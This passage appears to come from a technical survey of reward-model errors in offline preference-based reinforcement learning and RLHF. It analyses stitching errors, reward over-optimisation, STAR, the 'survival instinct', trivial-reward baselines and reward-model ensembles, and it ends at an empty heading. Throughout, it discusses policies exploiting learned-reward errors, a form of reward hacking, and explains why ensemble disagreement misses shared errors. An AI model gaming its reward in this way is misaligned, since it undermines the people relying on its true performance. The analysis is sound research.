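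Giving up stitching would probably make the policy worse, since no dataset of practical size is likely to contain a complete optimal trajectory, as *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) argues for scheduling problems. But *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most earlier algorithms stitch only implicitly. The same value updates produce both good and bad joins, so there is no separate stage at which someone could check them.

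### How step errors add up

If every label along a path is too high by $\varepsilon$, the path's discounted value is too high by

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Tu and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$, so the total is $100\varepsilon$. An error of 0.05 per step is too small to see on a plot of labels that run from −1 to 1, but it adds up to an error of 5 in the value.

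An equal error on every step adds a constant to the return, which is harmless when all episodes have the same length. Overestimation misleads the policy when one path accumulates more of it than another. Repetition can easily cause this. For example, a robot whose gait repeats every 20 steps, with one overrated step per cycle, can accumulate about 5.5 times the error on that step.

The loss in true performance has a limit. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the discounted return of policy $\pi$ under the true rewards and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for its return under the labels. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true rewards and $\hat\pi$ the best under the labels. Since $J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)$ is at least $J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)$,

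$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \left[J_r(\pi^*) - J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)\right] + \left[J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) - J_r(\hat\pi)\right] \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the largest error, in either direction, on any step. To reach this limit, the labels would have to underrate every step of the good policy and overrate every step of the chosen one. In the six-state example, the corresponding limit over two undiscounted steps is 4, and the actual loss is 1.

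### Why pessimism about unfamiliar actions misses it

*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), like most work on offline learning, attributes overestimation to actions that the data do not contain. The standard algorithms guard against these actions.

In the six-state example, however, the dataset contains both steps of the bad path. TD3+BC penalizes the policy for departing from recorded actions, but 1→4 is a recorded action. CQL would lower the value of 4→5 somewhat, because only one of the three recordings that reach state 4 continues to state 5. The size of that penalty depends on how often the action occurs, so it would be the same if the label were correct.

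IQL can avoid the bad path, though for a reason unrelated to the error. Its estimate for state 4 is an expectile of the recorded continuations, which are labeled 3, 1.5 and 1.5. With $\tau = 0.9$, the expectile is 2.73, so going to state 4 scores 4.23, which is still higher than the 4 for state 3. With $\tau = 0.7$, the expectile is 2.31 and the score drops to 3.81, so IQL chooses state 3. But if every label in the table had been correct, 1-4-5 would have been the best path, and IQL with the more cautious setting would still have chosen state 3.

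Tu and colleagues argue that step-level constraints of this kind do not fully address stitching errors caused by an inaccurate reward model. As evidence, they cite their own method's average score of 82.9 on the crowd-labelled locomotion tasks, well above the scores of IQL and TD3+BC. The result fits their explanation, but their method also differs in its policy network and in how it combines reward models, so the gap does not isolate the effect of stitching errors.

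More data of the same kind can improve the value estimate for a rarely tried action, but it would not help much when the reward model overrates a step. The model will overrate every similar step in the new recordings too, which will reinforce the wrong value estimate.

### Over-optimisation in language models

*Over-optimisation* means optimising a learned reward so far that it keeps rising while true performance stalls or falls. According to *OPRIDE* (2026), over-optimising the learned reward in the offline setting inflates the value estimates, which then produce a worse policy. The idea came to this field from work on language models, where Gao and colleagues measured the effect systematically.

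"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because the experiments needed a true reward that could be consulted any number of times. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. Language models were then optimised against the smaller reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score.

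They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the optimised policy's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of preference data. Under the first formula, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and the gain falls back to zero at $d = 4$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

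Gao and colleagues infer from the fall in true reward after its peak that some of the reward model's errors violate the assumption of independent normal noise behind the formula for $\hat X$ above. Under that assumption, a higher learned score would always mean a higher expected true reward, though the gain would be smaller than it seemed, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the learned score but never fall. The errors in the six-state example also violate the assumption, because they are attached to particular steps and the policy can learn to favor those steps.

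The pattern also appears in methods without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to results from methods that train a language model directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

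Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Beyond this point, more comparisons raised the peak true reward and reduced over-optimisation. They did not find a clear rule for how the coefficients change with the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

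$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}.$$

The useful amount of optimisation grows only with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 more units of divergence. Optimising beyond that point adds risk without increasing the achievable gain. This follows from a model in which each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, the fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

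I would not carry these numbers over to robots.

### What changes when the data are fixed

Aouad and colleagues' rule assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, whereas a robot's reward model has to generalise from 2,000 comparisons to a million or more steps. Policies also find errors differently in the two settings. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the language model keeps writing new answers and the reward model scores each one, so training can produce answers unlike anything in the preference data. In offline learning, all the labels are fixed before policy training starts.

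The policy can therefore exploit only the errors it can reach through transitions in the dataset. If no recording had gone from state 4 to state 5, the label of 3 would not exist, and only a wrong estimate by the value network could draw the policy toward that move. On some datasets, this restricts the policy so much that even badly wrong labels do little harm.

Fixed data also remove two safeguards. A team that trains the policy online can show people its latest behaviour, collect new comparisons and correct the reward model. The team can also measure true performance during training and stop near the peak. An offline learner can rely only on its own value estimates, which in the six-state example rise to 4.5 for a path worth 3.

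Some authors use the term more broadly. Yang and colleagues apply it to their mismatched labels. STAR, a method that tries to prevent the problem while fitting the reward model, applies it to a reward model that has become overconfident about its training comparisons.

### Capping the margin: STAR

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a property of the preference loss. Let $m$ be the margin, the preferred segment's total reward minus the other's. The loss for one comparison, $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, keeps falling as $m$ grows, so fitting keeps widening the margin even after the model ranks the two segments correctly. This *margin inflation* raised the label of 4→5 without limit in the calculation above.

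Their remedy is to soften the answers. Instead of training the model to predict the judge's choice with probability 1, they train it to predict that choice with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now a small constant that they choose. The loss becomes $\ln(1 + e^{-m}) + \varepsilon m$, and its minimum lies at

$$m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With their setting of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the target margin is 2.94. A model that has already reached it gains nothing by exaggerating further.

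The cap limits the error in the six-state example but does not remove it. If the other five rewards keep their true values, the softened loss is lowest when the label of 4→5 is about 3.85, which is finite but still well above the true value of 2. The stitched path then scores 4.85 against 4. The true margins are only 0.5 to 2.5, so a target of 2.94 for every pair still exaggerates them. The cap also does not help divide credit among the steps of a segment, because it applies only to the difference between totals.

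STAR's second part acts on the policy. It trains an extra, conservative value network that bootstraps only from recorded actions, using a soft maximum that can range from their average value to their highest. A penalty then keeps the policy close to the actions to which this network assigns high values. Bai and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the value computed with an ordinary maximum never exceeds the standard optimal value. But both values use the learned rewards, so this bound does not protect against a wrong label on a recorded step. In the six-state example, the conservative value of the stitched path is still 4.5.

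On Cheetah Run, where a simulated two-legged runner must go fast, Bai and colleagues compared the average value estimate over 10,000 states with the true discounted return of the current policy. STAR overestimated by 7%, while two earlier preference-based methods, MRN and SURF, overestimated by 25% and 32%. Bai and colleagues attribute the smaller error to STAR's policy penalty. However, they compared whole methods, and the agents were learning by trial and error, so the result does not show how much STAR reduces overestimation offline. Part of each percentage may also reflect the poorly determined scale of the learned rewards.

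Experiments that remove the parts one at a time, again with trial and error allowed, give better evidence that both contribute. On Cheetah Run, the full method scored 713.5, compared with 609.2 without the softened answers, 579.7 without the policy penalty and 491.5 without either. On a task where a robot arm opens a window, the success rates were 65.0%, 50.0%, 41.2% and 10.0%, in the same order. A larger $\varepsilon$ worked best on tasks with few comparisons and a smaller one on tasks with many, as expected if softening counteracts overfitting.

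For the offline tests, Bai and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 human comparisons per task. DTR in this table is the method of Tu and colleagues, and Robosuite is a set of tasks in which a robot arm lifts or moves objects:

| Method | AntMaze (4 datasets) | Locomotion (4 datasets) | Robosuite (4 datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| DTR | 55.9 | 88.7 | 74.3 |
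| STAR | 58.7 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| IQL with true rewards | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

Bai and colleagues report an average improvement of 29.7% over the best existing methods on the D4RL tasks, which are the first two groups. The gain over DTR is much smaller, about 4%, with STAR averaging 75.1 and DTR 72.3 over those eight datasets. STAR's scores on the individual mazes have standard deviations of 10 to 17 points. On Robosuite, inverse preference learning, which learns no separate reward model, scored 79.3, slightly better than STAR. STAR clearly improves on a standard reward model in the mazes and in locomotion, but its offline scores do not separate the effect of the softened answers from that of the policy penalty.

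## When wrong reward labels do little harm

Labels that overrate a step can lead a policy onto a worse path. But on several standard datasets, a learner that receives no useful rewards scores about as well as one that receives the true rewards, so biased labels can do little damage. A good score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that the labels were right.

### Replacing every reward with a constant

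Shin and colleagues checked for this before they tested their own preference method. They trained policies on D4RL datasets with the true rewards, then with every reward set to the dataset's average, then with every reward set to zero. The algorithm was advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that higher returns followed. These are some of the resulting true returns, averaged over three training runs:

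| Dataset | True rewards | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |

Shin and colleagues label the fourth column of returns only "random". The column appears to show the return of a random policy, not of a policy trained on random rewards, because its value is the same for all five HalfCheetah datasets and close to the benchmark's random-policy return of −280.

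The last column measures how much a policy loses without informative rewards. Let $G$ be the return with true rewards, and let $A$, $Z$ and $P$ be the returns with average rewards, with zero rewards and from the random policy. Then

$$\text{degradation} = 100 \times \frac{\max\left(G - \max(A,Z,P),\,0\right)}{G - \min(A,Z,P)}.$$

For Maze2D-medium this is $(134.6 - 44.8)/(134.6 - 30.5)$, or 86.3%. In that task a ball must reach a fixed target, but in the recordings it travels between random points, so a learner needs rewards to identify which parts to use. Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and ran their main experiments on the five datasets that met it: two mazes, a traffic simulation, a kitchen robot and HalfCheetah-random.

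The degradation percentage can mislead. HalfCheetah-random qualifies, although true rewards add only 59 to the return there, less than half a point on the normalised score. A low percentage can also mean that the algorithm made poor use of the true rewards. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, AWR reached a return of only 670 with true rewards, a normalised score of about 8, so its 11% degradation is weak evidence about whether rewards matter on that dataset.

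### Why zero rewards turn learning into imitation

AWR chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the recorded action, $V(s)$ is the return to expect from that state, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour better actions. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V$ are both zero and every weight is $e^0 = 1$. Only $\log \pi(a\mid s)$ remains, which is the objective of plain imitation. The policy is then about as good as the recordings, and expert recordings can produce an expert policy without any rewards. IQL weights its imitation in a similar way, so zero rewards should have the same effect on it.

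A constant reward other than zero also leads to imitation if all recordings have the same length. If some end early, the return depends on how long each recording lasts. Suppose every reward is 1 and two recordings pass through the same state, one lasting another 400 steps and the other another 600. Without discounting, $V$ is 500 at that state, so the action taken there has an advantage of +100 in the longer recording and −100 in the shorter one. AWR then favours actions that kept the robot upright for longer.

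The returns fit this account. Training with the average reward gave higher returns than training with zero reward on all five Hopper datasets, where falls end episodes, but on only three of the five HalfCheetah datasets, where episodes run to the time limit. Comparisons between equal-length segments don't determine this constant, so a learned reward can raise or lower performance on Hopper for reasons unrelated to what the judge preferred.

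### The survival instinct

Imitation cannot explain a policy that does much better than the recordings. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) obtained such policies even with misleading rewards. On Hopper-medium, plain imitation scored 53.3. ATAC, an algorithm that trains a policy against low value estimates that still fit the data, scored 91.5 after they reversed the sign of every true reward.

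Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low values to whatever the recordings do not cover, and bootstrapping passes those low values back to earlier steps. The policy therefore avoids actions that would eventually take it outside the recorded states. They call this tendency the *survival instinct*. Plain imitation lacks this tendency because it copies each action regardless of where the action leads.

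The effect can overcome reversed rewards. Suppose every step of steady hopping has a label of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so hopping forever is worth −100. Suppose also that the algorithm values any state outside the recordings at −200. A robot that falls into such a state after 10 steps collects about −10 on the way and then −181 after discounting, or about −190 in total. Hopping is still the better choice, even though every step has the lowest possible label. The policy therefore stays upright, which is much of what Hopper's true reward measures.

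Li and colleagues also built a grid in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for touching a key and -1 for touching lava. Recordings ended early if the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Training with zero, random or reversed rewards produced the same policy in each case, and it reached the key. Imitating the same recordings failed.

Their theorem guarantees a nearly optimal policy from wrong labels under three main conditions:

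- **Coverage.** The recordings include the states and actions that the best policy visits.
- **Pessimism.** The algorithm performs well on the given labels and also on every reward function that agrees with them inside the data but may be much lower outside it.
- **Positive data bias.** Among policies that stay within the recordings, any that does nearly as well as possible on the wrong labels also does nearly as well as possible on the true reward.

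The remaining shortfall shrinks as the dataset and the degree of pessimism grow, and the policy rarely leaves the recorded states. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC and several other algorithms meet the pessimism condition, but they do not prove it for IQL, CQL or the Decision Transformer.

This theorem depends mainly on positive data bias, which nobody can verify without knowing the true reward. The assumption holds when an optimal policy made all the recordings, since staying within them then requires acting optimally. It can also hold for poor recordings if the longer ones are better, which Li and colleagues call *length bias*. It fails in the six-state example from the previous section, where every path stays within the data and has the same length, so only the labels can separate the good path from the bad one.

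The bias can also keep the policy from learning what the user wants. If every recording shows a robot limping, pessimism will keep the policy limping, and correct rewards for walking normally may not change that.

### Zero, random and reversed rewards on D4RL

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. For the random condition, they gave each step an independent label between 0 and 1. These are ATAC's normalised scores, averaged over ten training runs:

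| Dataset | Imitation | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

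Hopper-medium has a strong length bias, with scores almost proportional to episode length, and training on wrong rewards worked slightly better than training on the true ones. The medium-replay datasets contain many ways to stay upright, some much slower than others, so reversing the rewards lowered ATAC's score by more than 40 points. HalfCheetah never falls, so its episodes have no length bias, and training on wrong rewards worked about as well as imitation or worse.

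With varied recordings, a learner can therefore achieve more with good labels and lose more with bad ones. The loss is greater for IQL, which many preference experiments use. On Hopper-medium-replay, IQL scored 61.0 with true rewards, 16.5 with zeros, 1.5 with random rewards and 3.5 with reversed ones.

The labels barely affected the Decision Transformer's score on some datasets. On Hopper-medium, it scored between 62.4 and 63.5 under all four kinds of reward, although Li and colleagues always conditioned it on a return among the top 10% according to the labels in use. With reversed rewards, that target corresponds to some of the worst recordings. A return-conditioned policy may therefore withstand reward bias partly because it makes little use of the reward. On Hopper-medium-replay, where the labels mattered more, the Decision Transformer's score fell from 84.0 to between 60.7 and 68.8.

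These figures are close to a best case for wrong rewards. For every algorithm except the Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues tried four settings for each dataset and kind of label and kept the one with the highest true score. A team with only learned rewards could not choose its degree of pessimism that way.

### How the recordings end

The Hopper and Walker2d results also depend on a change to the data. D4RL marks a fall as the end of an episode, so value learning counts no reward after it and sets the value after a fall to 0. With reversed rewards, 0 is better than the −100 for hopping forever in the calculation above, and the best policy would fall at once. Li and colleagues therefore deleted the final step of each fall from the datasets with wrong rewards. The fallen state then no longer appears in the data, so pessimism gives it a low value.

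To separate the effect of this deletion from that of the labels, Li and colleagues also ran the value-learning algorithms on the true rewards with the falls deleted. ATAC scored about the same on most of these datasets. CQL's score on Walker2d-medium dropped from 81.4 to 2.1, close to its 2.0 with zero rewards. Deleting the falls was enough to cause CQL's failures on Walker2d, so they are poor evidence that it is sensitive to rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that value learning becomes less stable without marked endings.

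Endings matter in the opposite way for Meta-World's table-top tasks. The original suite runs every episode for 500 steps, whether or not the arm succeeds, which Li and colleagues say gives no positive bias in general. They changed it so that an episode ended when the arm succeeded, and the data marked the task as over. Failed episodes ran to the time limit without this marker, so a pessimistic algorithm assigned a low value to what came next. On a task where the arm must reach a target, ATAC succeeded in 81% to 83% of trials with wrong rewards, compared with 86% with true rewards and 59% for imitation.

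### A harder test with mostly random actions

All of Li and colleagues' Meta-World recordings came from a competent scripted controller, usually with some noise added to its actions. *OPRIDE* repeats the test with much weaker data. Only 50 of its 1,000 recordings per task come from such a controller. In the other 950, the controller took a random action 80% of the time. The learned rewards came from just 10 comparisons, and the scores are averages over five training runs:

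| Task | Zero | Random | Reversed | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |

The learned rewards clearly helped on sweep, coffee-push and push-wall. On push they beat zero rewards by only 1.6 points, well within the variation between runs, and on soccer they barely beat reversed rewards. The runs in the "learned" column also used a rule that discounts future rewards more heavily where value estimates disagree, so some of the improvement may come from that rule rather than the labels.

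Reversed rewards cut the push score from 57.5 to 4.6. On this dataset, misleading labels did far more damage than empty ones. Rewards learned by four earlier preference methods, each using 10 comparisons, also did poorly on push, with scores between 1.8 and 30.7.

That would mean those methods' labels were worse than no labels, but the zero-reward score is puzzling. The policy learner was IQL, which should reduce to imitation when all rewards are zero, yet *OPRIDE* elsewhere gives a score of 1.2 for behaviour cloning on push. It does not explain why the two scores differ. Compared with 1.2, three of the four earlier methods clearly learned something useful, while the fourth method's 1.8 is within the variation between runs.

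*OPRIDE* attributes the contrast with Li and colleagues' results to the small share of scripted data. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' theory, since mostly random recordings offer many ways to stay within the data without completing the task. But the two studies also differ in noise level, number of recordings and measure of success, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the share of scripted data.

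### Reading a locomotion score

Learned rewards on these datasets should be compared with imitation and with offline RL trained on wrong rewards, rather than with a normalised score of 0. In Li and colleagues' results, plain imitation averages 52.2 across the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert locomotion datasets. IQL with zero rewards averages 48.8, and ATAC averages 70.0 with zero rewards and 60.0 with reversed ones. The averages of about 50 that Yuan and colleagues found for CQL with learned rewards are therefore no better than imitation, although they might look like half of expert performance. Tu and colleagues' average of 82.9 is well above all of these baselines, so it is stronger evidence that a learned reward helped.

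Some of the nine datasets are also better than others for testing a reward model. With IQL, true rewards give scores 38 to 56 points higher than zero rewards on four of them (medium-replay for Hopper and Walker2d, and medium-expert for Hopper and HalfCheetah). On the other five the gap is only 4 to 16 points, which leaves little room to tell a good reward model from a bad one. Shin and colleagues had found no degradation on Hopper-medium-replay with AWR, so the algorithm matters as well as the dataset.

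Later work still uses the insensitive datasets. *OPRIDE* includes HalfCheetah-medium in a further comparison, where its own method and three others score between 41.5 and 42.4, close to the 42.2 for imitation in Li and colleagues' experiments. On Hopper-medium the four methods score between 23.0 and 38.5, all below the 53.3 for imitation. The two studies used different code, so small gaps mean little, but the results on both datasets give little support to any of the four reward models.

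Such results would be easier to interpret with a trivial-reward baseline, which trains the same algorithm on the same data with every label set to zero or a constant. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) runs this check with zero, random and reversed rewards, and treats a dataset as unsuitable for preference experiments if algorithms trained with these wrong rewards still perform well on it.

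Li and colleagues propose a summary number for the same purpose. With $J^*$ as an estimate of the best possible return, they compute

$$\frac{J^*}{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}})}.$$

If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three is 80, the result is 5; if the worst is 50, it is 2. A high number means that the policy still performed well under the most harmful of the three labellings. For judging a learned reward, the best trivial result, which Shin and colleagues' measure uses, is a more useful comparison than the worst, because there is no evidence that the reward model contributed anything unless it beats that result.

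Researchers can also compare the labels directly with the true rewards when a benchmark supplies them. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports the correlation between learned and true rewards alongside the policy's score, for locomotion and Adroit tasks with human preferences. Adding a constant to the rewards or rescaling them does not change the correlation, so it does not measure errors in offset or scale, both of which equal-length comparisons determine poorly. In the six-state example, the labels rank every compared pair correctly, but their correlation with the true rewards across the six steps is only 0.60.

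## What an ensemble of reward models can and cannot detect

Researchers can compare reward labels with true rewards only on a benchmark that supplies the true rewards. Elsewhere, a common check is to train several reward models, called a *reward-model ensemble*, on the same preferences and see where their labels differ. Models initialized differently may assign different labels where the preferences don't determine the value, so researchers can treat the spread as a warning. This check can detect errors that vary from one model to the next, but not a mistake that every model makes, because the labels still agree.

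### Making the members differ

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to change only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Shin and colleagues found this was enough to produce a varied set of reward functions. Training time grows in proportion to the number of members, but a standard robot reward model has only about 70,000 weights, so training five takes little time.

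Changing the random seed makes less difference in a reward model built from a language model than in one trained from scratch, because the model usually begins as a copy of a pretrained language model and only its new output layer starts from random weights. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built their five-member ensembles this way in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

Another method gives each member different data. *OPRIDE* trains its reward models by statistical bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the bootstrapping of value estimates. Each member gets its own sample of the comparisons, usually drawn with replacement and as large as the original set. A sample of 2,000 then contains about 1,260 different comparisons. This makes the members differ more, but each learns from less data, which is why Coste and colleagues gave every member the full set.

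Separate output heads save computation because the members share all layers except the last, and one pass through the network produces every member's label. *OPRIDE* gives the computation for $M$ heads on a network of $L$ layers as $1 + (M-1)/L$ times that of a single model. Five members with three layers then need 2.3 times as much computation as one, instead of five times.

In language models the saving matters much more. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter model with three separate models of that size. Policies trained against the two ensembles earned similar rewards from a larger "gold" model. The shared version needed one pass through the preference data, while each separate model needed three.

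Heads on a shared network see the same features, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues note that Gleave and Irving had earlier found that disagreement among such heads was only weakly related to their error. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their own result was better because the tasks were different, but they did not test this.

The method that takes the most compute is to repeat the pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each. This let them compare ensemble members from the same pretraining run with members from different runs.

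### What averaging removes

Take one recorded step with true reward $r$, and suppose member $i$ labels it

$$\hat r_i = r + b + e_i.$$

Here $b$ is the error that all members share, and $e_i$ is the rest of member $i$'s error. Each $e_i$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ over repeated training, and the correlation between any two members' $e_i$ is $\rho$. The reward bias of a single model, as defined earlier, is $b + e_i$.

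The average of $N$ labels has the error $b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i$. Squaring this and taking the expectation leaves $b^2$ plus the variance of the second term, because the $e_i$ average zero. That variance contains $N$ variances of size $\sigma^2$ and $N(N-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$, all divided by $N^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar r - r)^2\right] = b^2 + \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = b^2 + \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}.$$

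Only the last term shrinks as members are added. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the expected squared error is:

| Members | $b=0$, $\rho=0$ | $b=0$, $\rho=0.5$ | $b=0.5$, $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

In the last column, adding four members removes about a third of the error, and adding another 95 removes about a tenth of what is left.

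Whether a shared error belongs to $b$ or $\rho\sigma^2$ depends on which steps one imagines repeating. Suppose an annotator happened to see several fast runs that included a stumble, so every ensemble member overrates stumbling. Accidents like this average out across many possible preference datasets, so they fall under $\rho\sigma^2$ in the formula. A team has only one dataset, though, so the resulting error is as fixed as $b$, and retraining with new seeds removes neither.

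*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a theorem that extends this point to the policy. It considers $n$ reward models drawn independently from one training procedure and a policy optimised for their average. As $n$ grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy optimised for the procedure's expected reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. That limiting policy is the best achievable if the expected reward equals the true reward, but otherwise a larger ensemble only brings the result closer to that of optimising the wrong reward.

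### What disagreement leaves out

A natural measure of disagreement is the average squared distance of the labels from their mean. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive its expected value, which in the notation above is

$$\frac{N-1}{N}(1-\rho)\sigma^2.$$

The shared error $b$ does not affect the expected disagreement, because adding the same number to every label shifts the mean by that number and leaves each label's distance from the mean unchanged. With five members, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the expected disagreement is 0.4 whether $b$ is 0, 0.5 or 50.

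An ensemble can have low disagreement and high error. Suppose the five members of one ensemble have independent errors with variance 1. Their disagreement is 0.8, and the squared error of their average is 0.2. In a second ensemble, all five members share an error with variance 1, and each also has an independent error with variance 0.1. Disagreement falls to 0.08, but the squared error of the average rises to 1.02, about five times that of the first ensemble.

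Afrin and Shihab also prove that no statistic can recover the shared error from the labels alone. Adding any amount $h$ to the true reward and subtracting $h$ from every member's error leaves the labels unchanged, so nothing computed from them can distinguish the two cases. Detecting a shared error requires either outside evidence, such as a true reward or a new comparison, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

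Several causes of reward bias in robot control lead ensemble members to make the same errors. Members that cannot distinguish two steps worth 9 and 1 all tend to label both 5, so their labels agree but are off by 4 on each step. In the six-state example, the preference loss tends to raise the label of the step from state 4 to state 5 whatever the seed. Their labels differ mostly on steps unlike any in the compared segments, where the starting weights have more influence.

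One way to express how much the members overlap is an effective number of members,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

which is the number of independent models whose average would have the same error variance. Afrin and Shihab estimated it for language-model evaluators scoring answers, and found that four evaluators were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of evaluators would be worth only 1.8. The estimate may be too pessimistic. They measured errors against another learned evaluator, and any noise in that evaluator looks exactly like an error that all four share.

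### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

A policy learner needs one reward per step, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the members. Coste and colleagues compared three. With $k$ members whose rewards are $R_1, \dots, R_k$,

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i \left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2.$$

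They call the minimum *worst-case optimisation* and the variance penalty *uncertainty-weighted optimisation*. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement lowers the reward. These invented labels from three members, already on a common scale, show how the rules differ with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Action | Members' labels | True reward | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
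| A | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1, 2, 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −2.33 |
| C | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.67 |
| D | 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.92 |

If only A, B and C are available, the mean selects B because a single member badly overrates it. The minimum and the variance penalty avoid this mistake by selecting A, but they miss C, the best action, whose labels are right on average but widely spread. A weaker variance penalty, with any $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.375, would select C, but no one could identify that range from the labels alone.

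Once D is available, all three rules select it, because every ensemble member overrates it by at least 3.5 and the members give it nearly the same reward. Coste and colleagues argue that using the minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overestimate the reward, which is not the case for D.

The minimum and the penalty also depend on the scale of each member's rewards, which preference comparisons don't determine well. Doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, and a member whose labels all happen to be lower than the other members' will supply the minimum at every step. Even subtracting the same amount from the reward at every step can change the policy in a task such as Hopper, where episodes can end early.

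### The first tests on language models

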